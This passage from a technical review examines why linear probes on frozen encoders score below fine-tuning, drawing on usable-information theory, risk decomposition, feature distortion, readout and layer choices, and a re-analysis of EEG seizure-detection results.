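The remaining question is what the word "usable" means, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that both sides can accept. Choose a family *V* of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let *H_V*(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of *V* can reach when it predicts the label *Y* from *X*, and let *H_V*(*Y* | ∅) be the lowest it can reach without seeing *X*. The usable information is the improvement:

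*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y* | ∅) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

If the family of predictors *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which no processing of *X* can increase, as Alain and Bengio noted of a network's layers. If the family is restricted, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much Shannon information as the plain text, though a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. An encoder similarly makes information in its input more usable to a linear classifier.

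The two circles from the rhythm example show how much usable information depends on the choice of family. With two equally likely classes, *H_V*(*Y* | ∅) is 1 bit. The best linear classifier of *a* and *b* does no better than guessing, so *H_V*(*Y* | *X*) is also 1 bit and the usable information is zero. If the classifier may also use the squares of *a* and *b*, *H_V*(*Y* | *X*) falls to zero and the usable information rises to 1 bit, even though the representation is the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation encoding the label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information and low usable information.

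This definition also strengthens the case against fine-tuned scores. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models fine-tuned with no frozen parameters also count as a predictive family. But full fine-tuning can in principle reach any setting of the weights, so the family is the same whether the weights start from pretrained values or random ones. By this measure, a pretrained encoder and an untrained copy offer the same usable information. Pretraining instead changes how easily training finds a good member of the family from the available labels. A fine-tuned score therefore measures the combined effect of the starting weights, the labels and the training recipe.

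With a fixed number of labels, an evaluator can also usually estimate usable information more reliably for a small family of probes than for a large one. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample, and the bound grows with the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its members can fit random noise. A similar worry motivates control tasks.

### Linear separability as an error term

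Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, turn these ideas into an accounting scheme for linear probe scores. They compare four error rates, each with one more limitation than the last:

- *E*₁: the best encoder of a given architecture, with the best linear probe.
- *E*₂: the encoder that self-supervised training produces from unlimited data, with the best linear probe.
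- *E*₃: the same encoder, with a probe trained on a limited number of labels.
- *E*₄: an encoder pretrained on limited data, with the same limit on labels. This is the ordinary test error.

The ordinary test error is then a sum:

*E*₄ = *E*₁ + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E*₃ − *E*₂) + (*E*₄ − *E*₃)

Dubois and colleagues divide the probe's error into approximation error, usability error, probe generalisation error and encoder generalisation error. Usability error is large when pretraining fails to make the classes linearly separable. They estimate *E*₂ by the probe's error on its own training images and *E*₁ by the training error of a network of the same architecture trained on labels. They therefore treat a nonlinear arrangement of the classes as a fault of the encoder, whereas the masked autoencoder researchers treated it as a limitation of the probe. The definition of usability error doesn't specify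 a family of probes, however, and the same encoder would have a different usability error with quadratic probes.

Lowering usability error often raises probe generalisation error. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image has no generalisation error, because the probe does equally badly on old and new images. An encoder that gives every image its own coordinate lets the probe fit its training images perfectly, but the probe learns nothing that applies to new ones. Real encoders lie between these extremes, and the best choice depends on the number of labels. With all the ImageNet labels, a wide convolutional network pretrained with the SwAV method scored 76%, against 74% for a transformer pretrained with the MSN method. With three labelled images per class, SwAV scored 37% and MSN 63%.

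Across 169 image encoders, Dubois and colleagues found that usability was once the largest source of error, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation then became the largest. A more flexible probe reduces usability error but tends to increase generalisation error, so if a linear probe already overfits, adding hidden layers may not help. In *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023) found that a nonlinear probe reached 68.5% on ImageNet, compared with 65.6% for a linear one. However, nonlinear probes peaked within a few passes through the data and then overfitted, while linear ones never did. Bordes and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting nonlinear probes as well. The overfitting is a reason to stop training early, which requires setting aside some labels for validation.

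### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also damage the features it starts from. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove this for a network with two linear layers, which predicts

*v*ᵀ*Bx*

where the matrix *B* is the pretrained encoder and the vector *v* is the classifier, or head. A linear probe trains only *v*, and fine-tuning trains both. If the prediction for a training example *x* is off by *e*, the gradient of the squared error with respect to *B* is 2*e* *vx*ᵀ. Now take an input *u* perpendicular to every training input. Since *x*ᵀ*u* = 0, no update changes *Bu*. Fine-tuning therefore alters the features of inputs like those in the training set and leaves the features of perpendicular inputs as they were. The head, which trains at the same time, adapts to the altered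 features and no longer fits the unaltered ones.

Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the pretrained encoder outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is exactly the right feature, and all the training examples have *x*₂ = 0. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 2 and is correct everywhere. Fine-tuning with small steps from a head weight of 0 ends with a head weight of about 1.25 and an encoder that outputs about 1.6*x*₁ + *x*₂. Their product, about 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂, fits the training data perfectly but predicts 1.25 for the input (0, 1), where the answer is 2.

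Stopping fine-tuning early does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the pretrained features are perfect, the error on shifted data stays above zero throughout fine-tuning, while a linear probe's error is zero. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on data like the training set because it can correct them. The remedy is to train a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from its head. In the example, the head would start at 2 and the training error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would not change the weights.

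They then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average of 6 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Shifted distribution, average of 10 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Sketches to other kinds of picture | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
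| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions, including CIFAR-10.1, were new test sets designed to closely resemble the old ones. Feature quality also mattered. With a weaker encoder on an animal-recognition task, fine-tuning won on the shifted data too, by 71% to 66%.

The evidence for the mechanism is more mixed than the scores. In the linear theory, fine-tuning does not move features outside the training directions. In the animal task, however, it moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167, nearly as far as the 0.0188 for familiar images. Probing first cut both movements to about a twentieth, which fits the theory better. Kumar and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wortsman and colleagues, who reduced the same trade-off by combining the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

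A cross-subject EEG test is a distribution shift too, so distortion of the pretrained features during fine-tuning is one possible reason EEGPT did better with its encoder frozen. But the theory favours freezing only where the pretrained features are good, and whether they are good for EEG is disputed.

The table supports both sides of the argument over fairness. On the sketches task, the fine-tuned score understates the representation's value by 24 points. But probing first and then fine-tuning beat the linear probe on both averages, so the probe score is still below what a careful user could get from the same encoder.

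### Which nonlinear probes are principled

Defenders of linear probes can argue that there is no natural limit on probe complexity once evaluators allow nonlinear probes, but Lee and Kondor (2026) propose one in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Suppose two language models give identical outputs for every input, and each computes its outputs from its last hidden layer with a linear map. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, the hidden vectors of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant shift if the output map includes offsets. The choice between these two sets of coordinates is arbitrary, so a probe family should not favour either. If it contains a probe *p*(*h*), it should also contain *p*(*Ah* + *b*) for any invertible matrix *A* and any shift *b*.

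The family of all continuous functions satisfies that condition, so a second condition requires the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. The only non-trivial families that satisfy both conditions are the polynomials up to some chosen degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2. Nothing in the principle limits the degree to 1, and the rule *a*² + *b*² that solves the rhythm example has degree 2.

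The practical obstacle to polynomial probes is their size. A probe of degree *ℓ* on *n* features has C(*n* + *ℓ*, *ℓ*) coefficients per class, where C counts combinations. For CBraMod's 200 averaged features and four classes, that is 804 coefficients for a linear probe and 81,204 for a quadratic one. Lee and Kondor therefore build quadratic terms from a few products of linear functions, a form that stays the same when the coordinates change. In one test, a probe had to judge whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 scores from simpler linear probes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear probe scored 0.755, a full quadratic 0.872 and a single product 0.955. The full quadratic was almost perfect on its training data, so it had overfitted. Lee and Kondor picked this task because agreement depends on a product of two features, so the result shows that such cases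 exist but not how common they are.

The theorem also applies less widely than its conclusion suggests. The symmetry is exact only at the last layer, and evaluators often probe earlier ones. A small neural network with a fixed number of hidden units meets the coordinate condition, since its first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. It fails only the second condition, because the sum of two such networks may need more units than either has. That makes it less convenient to analyse, which is a weak reason to distrust its scores. A linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights is itself not strictly independent of coordinates, because rescaling a feature changes the penalty.

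### What a user needs

People who think linear probes understate representations can accept all of this mathematics and still reject the conclusion. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, note that critics consider linear classification on frozen ImageNet features somewhat artificial. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what ELMo represents, and a probe that learns the task by itself would confound the result. But a hospital that wants to detect abnormal EEGs needs the most accurate detector it can build with its labels and computing power, and which component supplied the accuracy matters little to its patients. Similarly, someone building a parser would choose the probe that scored 93.9% over the one that scored 89.0%, whatever their selectivity.

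A linear probe takes little compute, which is a good reason to run one, but that does not make its result a good predictor of anything else, and training a small hidden layer on frozen features takes only slightly more. An evaluator can also credit the encoder fairly without a linear probe, either by subtracting the score of a randomly initialised control under any protocol or by reporting accuracy at several label budgets to show how much of it depends on labels.

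## The case that badly built probes cause much of the gap

The third view holds that bad choices in building the probe explain much of the gap between probing and fine-tuning. An evaluator has to choose a layer, a readout and a way to fit the classifier, and people on both sides of the argument about linearity tend to take these choices for granted. A bad choice lowers the score even when another linear classifier on the same frozen encoder would have done well. Evaluators can test this view by changing one choice at a time while keeping the encoder frozen and the classifier linear.

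### What averaging discards

Probes usually average all the tokens, which can remove the information needed to classify imagined movements. Imagining a left-hand movement weakens the rhythm mainly over the right side of the brain, and imagining a right-hand movement weakens it mainly over the left. Suppose an encoder outputs one token for each side of the brain, and one feature measures the strength of the rhythm. A left-hand trial gives 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and a right-hand trial gives 1 and 2. The average is 1.5 in both cases, so no classifier can use that feature to tell the trials apart. If the probe keeps the two tokens separate, a linear classifier can subtract the right value from the left and get +1 for the left-hand trial and −1 for the right-hand trial.

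A nonlinear probe solved the problem for the rhythm with random phase, but here a nonlinear probe on the averaged token fails too. An evaluator who tried both linear and nonlinear probes might wrongly conclude that the encoder had lost the information.

Fu and colleagues measured how much this matters for five EEG foundation models on three tasks. In the first, 54 people imagined moving their left or right hand. The score is balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. The other two tasks use brief voltage changes that follow a stimulus. The N170 is a dip about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a face, and the N400 is a dip about 400 milliseconds after a word, larger when the word does not fit its context. Forty people supplied the data for both. Scores on these two tasks are AUROC, the probability (in per cent) that the classifier ranks a random positive trial above a random negative one,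 so guessing again gives 50.

The researchers compared up to five readouts per model: the plain average, the average with the standard deviation, an average for each channel, an average for each channel with its standard deviation over time, and channel averages in four successive time bins. They first chose the readout for the final layer, then the best layer for that readout. They made both choices using data from people outside the test set, since choosing on test scores would inflate the result. Each cell of the table lists, in order, the scores for the averaged final layer, the final layer with the chosen readout, and the chosen layer with that readout.

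| Model | Imagined movement | N170 | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 50.4 → 76.1 → 76.2 | 57.1 → 68.8 → 77.5 | 62.6 → 71.2 → 77.6 |
| REVE | 59.7 → 77.0 → 80.5 | 70.9 → 73.4 → 80.8 | 72.6 → 75.8 → 78.5 |
| LaBraM | 51.4 → 69.7 → 76.0 | 56.1 → 67.0 → 75.1 | 66.0 → 70.9 → 76.0 |
| LUNA | 55.4 → 59.7 → 59.7 | 52.4 → 58.3 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 71.6 → 71.9 |
| CSBrain | 52.7 → 71.2 → 75.1 | 71.4 → 74.8 → 79.1 | 73.3 → 75.5 → 78.0 |

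A better readout helped in all 15 conditions, by between 2.3 and 25.7 points. The largest gain was CBraMod's on imagined movement. With the plain average it scored no better than guessing, and with channels and time bins kept apart it came second of the five models. (REVE came first, but its pretraining data included this dataset.)

For CBraMod on imagined movement, more than three quarters of the gain from the better readout came from keeping the layout of the tokens and did not depend on a larger classifier. The better readout raises the number of features from 200 to 49,600 (62 channels × 4 time bins × 200), which could by itself have explained the gain. Fu and colleagues also compressed those features to 200 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most and does not use the labels. The probe then scored 70.3 with the same number of inputs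 as the plain average provides.

The gain depends on the number of labels. For the three models tested this way, the gain on imagined movement was 8.4 to 8.8 points larger with all the training labels than with a tenth of them. CBraMod's gain with a tenth of the labels would still be about 17 points. On SEED-V, the emotion dataset, a better readout clearly helped only CBraMod and LaBraM.

### Reading an earlier layer

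Moving to a better layer added another 2.5 to 8.7 points in 12 of the 15 conditions. It made almost no difference for CBraMod and LUNA on imagined movement or for LUNA on the N400. On SEED-V, the effect was too uncertain to judge for any model.

The explanation may be that the last layers specialise in the pretraining task, as has been suggested for masked autoencoders. To test this, Fu and colleagues pretrained an eight-block encoder in two ways, once to reconstruct hidden signal and once to predict the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. On the N170, linear probes on the final layer scored 69.4 and 63.8 for the pretrained encoders and 70.6 for an untrained one. With the best layer, the scores were 74.4 and 74.5 for the pretrained encoders and 70.5 for the untrained one. Probing only the final layer would therefore make pretraining look harmful, while probing the best layer shows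 a gain of about four points. The encoders had fewer than 18 hours of pretraining data, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to larger models, but the reversal shows how much a comparison with an untrained encoder depends on the layer probed.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear regression probes on each layer of CBraMod to predict two quantities computed from the signal itself. The first was the average voltage at a single electrode between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, which measures the N170. The second was the logarithm of the power of the rhythms over the motor cortex between 8 and 30 cycles a second. The table gives *R*² on people outside the training set, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

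| Input to the linear regression | N170 voltage | Rhythm power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw EEG | 0.999 | −9.05 |
| Untrained CBraMod, first block | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Untrained CBraMod, last block | 0.46 | −0.67 |
| Pretrained CBraMod, first block | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Pretrained CBraMod, last block | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The voltage is an average of raw samples, so a linear regression recovers it from the raw signal almost perfectly. Power requires squaring the samples, so linear regression on the raw signal fails completely, as it did with the random-phase rhythm, but here on real recordings. After one block of the pretrained encoder, however, a linear regression recovers much of the power, which it cannot do after one block of the untrained encoder. CBraMod therefore performs much of the nonlinear step that a linear probe lacks, which weakens the claim that linear probes miss this kind of information in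 practice.

By the last block, the N170 voltage is much harder to recover, even harder than from the untrained encoder. This fits the classification results, in which CBraMod's first block did better on the N170 than its last.

A layer chosen on one dataset can work well on another, so evaluators do not always need a new search with labelled data for each task. Fu and colleagues tested this with CBraMod and REVE on five pairs of datasets, covering sleep stages, imagined movement, responses to flickering lights and responses to rare stimuli. The transferred layer beat the final one in all ten comparisons, by 0.9 to 12.8 points. Evaluators can also avoid choosing a layer by joining the features of the first, middle and last blocks, which helps in audio models too. With CBraMod, this scored 76.2 on imagined movement and 77.7 on the N170, as good as the chosen layer, but with REVE it was one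 to two points worse.

### How much of an adaptation gain this explains

Fu and colleagues also adapted the encoder on N170, which allows a direct comparison with the probe results. They added rank-8 LoRA matrices to all twelve blocks of CBraMod, which gave 307,200 trainable weights, and trained them on the task's labels. They then fitted a new linear probe to the adapted encoder, with the same readout as before.

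| CBraMod on the N170 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Frozen, final layer, plain average | 57.10 |
| Frozen, final layer, chosen readout | 68.77 |
| Frozen, layer chosen on validation data | 77.45 |
| Frozen, first block | 78.16 |
| Adapted with LoRA, final layer | 79.57 |

When both probes use the final layer, LoRA appears to add 10.80 points (79.57 − 68.77). Choosing a better frozen layer adds 8.68 points (77.45 − 68.77), about 80% of that gain, without changing the encoder. LoRA's apparent gain over the plain average is 22.47 points, and changing the readout and layer together recovers all but 2.12 of them.

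LoRA seems mainly to have carried information already available in earlier layers through to the last one. It raised the final layer's score by 10.80 points but the chosen earlier layer's by only 1.14, and after adaptation, choosing a layer no longer helped. The comparison shows that LoRA and layer choice reach similar scores, but not that they use the same features.

The 80% figure may not be treated as typical because, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, it comes from one model and one dataset, and they did not run the same test with full fine-tuning. The N170 also seems an unusually good case for early layers, because it is a simple feature of the raw signal. On imagined movement, choosing a layer added only 0.07 points for CBraMod, so layer choice cannot account for any improvement from adapting the encoder there.

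### Learned readouts in vision

An evaluator can let the probe learn a readout instead of choosing one by hand. This matters for image models such as MAE, whose pretraining does not require any single token to summarise the picture. The useful information is spread over the patch tokens, most of which may show background.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many attentive probes and proposes a cheaper one, efficient probing. It learns *M* query vectors instead of one, and each query weights the patch tokens by the same formula as in the simple attentive probe described earlier. If *a*ⱼᵢ is the weight that query *j* gives to token *h*ᵢ, the query's output is

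*y*ⱼ = *V*ⱼ Σᵢ *a*ⱼᵢ *h*ᵢ

where the learned matrix *V*ⱼ shortens the weighted average to a fraction 1/*M* of its length. The probe joins the *M* outputs and passes them to a linear classifier. With several queries, it can attend to different parts of an object at once, such as a bird's beak and its tail.

For ViT-B, whose tokens have 768 numbers, a linear classifier with 1,000 classes has 769,000 parameters. Thirty-two queries add 24,576 and the *V* matrices add 589,824, for a total of about 1.4 million. Earlier attentive probes also multiplied every token by a separate key matrix, which adds about 590,000 more. One such probe with 12 attention heads scored 75.1% on a frozen MAE, and efficient probing with 12 queries scored the same without the extra matrix. Both probes take little compute compared with running the encoder.

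The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning that efficient probing closes.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Efficient probing | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S | 47.4 | 64.6 | 80.6 | 52% |
| MAE, ViT-B | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 50% |
| MAE, ViT-L | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 | 33% |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 | 42% |
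| DINO, ViT-B | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 9% |
| iBOT, ViT-B | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 9% |

A better readout closes a third to a half of the gap for MAE and SimMIM, which learn by reconstructing pixels, but less than a tenth for DINO and iBOT, whose pretraining does train a summary token. Poor readout therefore cannot be the general explanation for the gap, at least in vision. The fine-tuned scores come from the encoders' original papers, which used different training recipes, so those recipes may explain part of the remaining gap.

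A narrower version of efficient probing still reached 70.3% on MAE ViT-B with a little over 200,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the linear probe, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more parameters. However, an attentive probe isn't strictly linear, because its attention weights depend on the tokens through an exponential. Some of its advantage could therefore support the first view, that linear probes miss nonlinear features. These experiments do not separate the two explanations.

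Lowe and colleagues found still larger gains from an attentive probe on iNaturalist 2021, which tests species identification. CAPI, a masked image model, rose from 47.6% with a linear probe to 80.7%, and MAE ViT-L rose from 51.8% to 76.3%. A learned readout can also lower accuracy, as it did for the larger iBOT model on ImageNet, which fell from 80.3% to 79.2%.

The two vision papers also report different linear scores for the ViT-L version of CAPI on ImageNet, 81.5% in one and 77.6% in the other. Their attentive scores are much closer, at 83.6% and 83.2%. The 3.9-point difference between the research groups' linear scores is larger than many of the differences that linear probes are supposed to detect.

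Attentive probes do not automatically solve the readout problem in EEG. Fu and colleagues tested one that used a single query over all the tokens. With this probe, CBraMod's final layer scored 56.6 on imagined movement, only six points above its score with plain averaging. The probe's weighted average still merges all the channels into one token. A probe that learned a weighting over time within each channel and kept the channels separate scored 71.3, still below the 76.1 from their best fixed readout.

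### Fitting the classifier

Poor training can also lower a linear probe's score. In the efficient probing experiments, adding a learned matrix between the averaged tokens and the classifier raised MAE's accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the matrix did not expand the set of rules the probe could learn. The improvement must have come from a change in which of those rules training found.

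Most evaluators train probes by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights. Take a probe trained on squared error, and a direction in feature space along which the features have variance *v*. With step size *η*, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights along that direction by 1 − *ηv*, so after *T* steps the fraction left is

(1 − *ηv*)ᵀ

where the superscript is the number of steps. With *η* = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, almost nothing remains if *v* is 1, but 90% remains if *v* is 0.01. The probe has then hardly begun to use that direction, however informative it is. Optimisers such as AdamW, which scale the step for each weight, reduce this problem without removing it.

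Ridge regression avoids the steps altogether. If the rows of *Z* are the features of *n* trials and *Y* holds the labels coded as numbers, the weights are

*W* = (*Z*′*Z* + *nλI*)⁻¹ *Z*′*Y*

where *Z*′ is the transpose of *Z*, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. Along a direction of variance *v*, this recovers a fraction *v*/(*v* + *λ*) of the unpenalised solution. With *λ* = 0.0001, that is 99% even when *v* is 0.01. The evaluator has no learning rate or stopping time to choose, only *λ*. The drawback is that squared error is not designed for classification, and it penalises a trial whose score overshoots the target on the correct side.

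OpenEEGBench, a benchmark of 12 EEG datasets, supports this kind of probe. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 58 encoders that differed only in the pretraining method and the pattern of hidden signal. The study applied a random projection to the frozen features, fitted ridge regression to the result, and repeated this with five seeds. The projection was the only random step in the evaluation. Among the 29 encoders pretrained by reconstruction, 11 were statistically indistinguishable from the best. When encoders are this close, a probe that sometimes stops training too early could easily change their ranking. Ridge regression removes that risk, but it can't recover information that a poor readout has already discarded.

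### A seizure-detection result that disappeared

A re-examination of one published result shows how large the effect of probe faults can be. Dani and Liebe (2026) studied seizure detection in ten-second windows from CHB-MIT, a dataset of scalp recordings from people with epilepsy. They continued to pretrain the last block of an encoder on unlabelled recordings from this dataset and then fitted a linear probe. They reported that this self-supervised adaptation raised CBraMod's AUROC from 54.14 with an ordinary linear probe to 83.67, a gain of 29.5 points. For BIOT, another EEG foundation model, the gain was 36.2 points. They used no labels to adapt the encoder, so these gains don't directly measure the benefit of supervised fine-tuning. But both methods are compared with the same baseline, a linear probe on a frozen encoder, and a fault in that probe would exaggerate the benefit of either.

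Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, ran the released code and wrote their own version of it. They found that the code loaded the pretrained weights for adaptation only if the user filled in a setting that was empty in every supplied file. So by default, it compared a probe on the pretrained encoder with a probe on a randomly initialised encoder whose last block had been adapted.

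Two more faults affected CBraMod's probe. CBraMod ends with a layer that turns each token back into a patch of signal, which it needs only for reconstruction during pretraining. The probe took its features from that layer instead of the encoder's output. The layer nearly erases 78 of the 200 directions in the token space, and those directions carried about two thirds of the variation in the encoder's output. The code also left dropout on. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and evaluators normally turn it off in a frozen encoder. With it on, the same window gave different features each time, and this random variation was more than twice as large as the variation between windows.

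Johny and Sankoorikal tested every combination of these last two faults, always starting the adaptation from the pretrained weights.

| Source of CBraMod's features | Dropout | Linear probe | Gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction layer | On | 65.36 | +8.67 |
| Reconstruction layer | Off | 83.29 | +2.06 |
| Encoder output | On | 87.12 | +0.40 |
| Encoder output | Off | 92.00 | +0.01 |

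With both faults corrected, the frozen probe scored 92.00, well above the published score for the adapted encoder, and adaptation gave no further gain. Each fault on its own lowered the score by 5 to 9 points, but together they lowered it by almost 27. For BIOT, whose probe already used the encoder's output, loading the pretrained weights alone reduced adaptation's gain from 38.1 points to 0.5. No configuration that Johny and Sankoorikal tried reproduced all the published scores, and none gave CBraMod's 54.14, so they could not confirm how Dani and Liebe had obtained it.

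The test was also weak. It used only two patients, and BIOT's frozen probe scored 41 on one and 64 on the other. The labelling rule counted a window as a seizure only if a seizure began or ended inside it, so a window in the middle of a long seizure counted as normal. At least 14 papers use this protocol.

Johny and Sankoorikal therefore corrected the labels, rotated the patients through five test groups and added a second dataset, Siena, with 14 people. With the original training recipe of ten passes through the data, BIOT still seemed to gain from adaptation, by 9.2 points on Siena. Adapting the encoder on random noise instead of EEG produced 7.6 of those points. They then gave every probe the same search over 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty, with up to 500 passes and early stopping on validation data. The frozen probe's score on Siena rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the gain from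 adaptation shrank to 1.7 points. Adaptation had apparently made the features easier to fit in ten passes, and this help became unnecessary when the probes were tuned and could train for longer.

Across 18 such comparisons, the tuned effects ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. In 12 of them, the evidence was precise enough to show that any effect was smaller than 3 points in either direction. The other six remain unresolved. In one, the average effect for CBraMod was 0.3 points, but the interval ran from −11 to +12. The 3-point limit is a choice made for the analysis, and only two comparisons would pass a 1-point limit. These results rule out gains of the published size in the settings tested, but a modest benefit is still possible.

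### How probe training affects the fine-tuning gap

In the same experiments, BIOT scored 87.5 on the original two-patient test after full supervised fine-tuning, but only 55.0 with a linear probe trained using the ten-pass recipe. A 32.5-point gap would normally suggest that the frozen representation was poor or that a linear classifier could not use it.

Two changes to the fitting procedure closed most of the gap, so neither explanation fits. The linear probe scored 79.1 when Johny and Sankoorikal rescaled each feature to have the same mean and spread. It scored 84.0 when they also used logistic regression, 3.5 points below fine-tuning. The encoder was frozen and the classifier linear throughout, so a badly trained probe caused about nine tenths of fine-tuning's apparent advantage.

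These numbers come from only two test patients, so they are a poor measure of BIOT's value. Logistic regression on an untrained copy of the network scored 89.1, higher than the fine-tuned model. On the five test groups, which give a more reliable comparison, fine-tuning beat the ten-pass probe by 17.7 points, and rescaling the features recovered about 7 of those points. Part of the remaining gap may reflect real benefits of training the encoder.

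Poor training can also lower a fine-tuned score. On the two-patient test, CBraMod scored 92.0 with a frozen linear probe but 85.0 after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had reported 88.9 for the same model with a different fine-tuning recipe, which is still below the probe's score. Johny and Sankoorikal ran an extensive search for the linear probes but tried only one fine-tuning recipe. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator puts similar effort into both methods.

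## Whether the gains from fine-tuning come from pretraining

A network may score higher after fine-tuning than under a linear probe because of what it learned from the task's labels rather than in pretraining. The higher score is evidence that the probe missed value in the pretrained encoder only if the same network does worse when trained on the task from scratch.

### The two differences to report

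Write *P* for the linear probe score, *F* for the score after full fine-tuning, and *S* for the score of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same labels. The probing gap is *F* − *P*. The gain from pretraining is *F* − *S*. The two are related by

*F* − *P* = (*F* − *S*) + (*S* − *P*)

The last term is the margin by which a network with no pretraining beats a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, and it can account for the whole probing gap.

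Suppose an encoder scores 55% with a linear probe and 75% after fine-tuning, so *F* − *P* is 20 points. If the same network reaches 75% when trained from random weights, *F* − *S* is zero, and the labels alone were enough to produce the fine-tuned score. If it reaches only 60%, pretraining accounts for 15 of the 20 points.

If *F* − *S* is zero, that result holds only for the number of labels used, because the pretrained network might have been ahead with fewer. A positive value shows that pretraining helped, but it may have done so by producing weights that are easy to train further rather than features already present in the frozen output. The untrained network usually needs a higher learning rate, and setting the rate too low for it inflates *F* − *S*, just as a badly fitted probe inflates *F* − *P*.

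### Comparisons with small specialist networks

Many evaluations report a different comparison, between a fine-tuned foundation model and a small specialist network. Lee, Barmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?*, tested two foundation models, LaBraM and NeuroGPT, on five tasks, always on people outside the training set. With the encoder frozen, LaBraM averaged 63.5% and the better version of NeuroGPT 66.3%. Full fine-tuning raised them to 74.2% and 74.5%. (LaBraM's classifier was linear, but NeuroGPT's had hidden layers, so only LaBraM's frozen score is a linear probe score.)

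The probing gap is therefore 8 to 11 points. But two specialist networks trained from scratch came close to the fine-tuned models: EEGInception reached 73.3% with about 22,000 weights, and EEGNet reached 73.1% with about 2,400. The fine-tuned models, with 0.7 to 5.9 million weights, scored about one point higher. Lee and colleagues report a margin of 0.5% in the abstract of the published version and 0.9–1.2% in an earlier version.

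These figures matter to someone choosing a model, who could simply use EEGNet, but they don't measure *S*, because EEGNet's architecture differs from LaBraM's. LaBraM trained from scratch might score far below 73%, in which case pretraining would have raised a large network to the level of a small one. EEG-FM-Compass also reports that specialist networks remain competitive with foundation models, and that result is ambiguous in the same way.

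The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Fine-tuning raised LaBraM's score from 29.7% to 61.4% on movement but lowered it from 67.0% to 64.3% on a working-memory task.

### How the gain changes with the number of labels

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, fine-tuned ten pretrained foundation models and also trained a randomly initialised copy of each with the same classifier. They repeated this with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels and kept the validation and test data fixed. The ten models come from their benchmark, EEG-Arena, released in September 2026, which covers 30 foundation models and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks.

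Averaged over models and tasks, *F* − *S* was 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 points with all of them. With at least 25% of the labels, all ten models gained from pretraining. So at least some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from pretraining.

The direction of the trend is surprising because pretraining is usually valued for saving labels, so one might expect a network without pretraining to catch up as labels accumulate. Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces general features, which the network needs enough labelled examples to align with a particular task. Alternatively, 2% of the labels may be too few for either network. That would be 126 trials in a training set of 6,300, and if both networks score near chance, no difference between them can appear.

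Either way, full fine-tuning extracts little extra value from pretraining when labels are scarce. *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing fine-tuned foundation models with compact networks and classical methods. The foundation models did well with plentiful data from many people, but with little data they often failed to beat the alternatives by a significant margin. Linear probing was weak throughout, so a weak probe result doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will beat a simpler method.

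### More pretraining data

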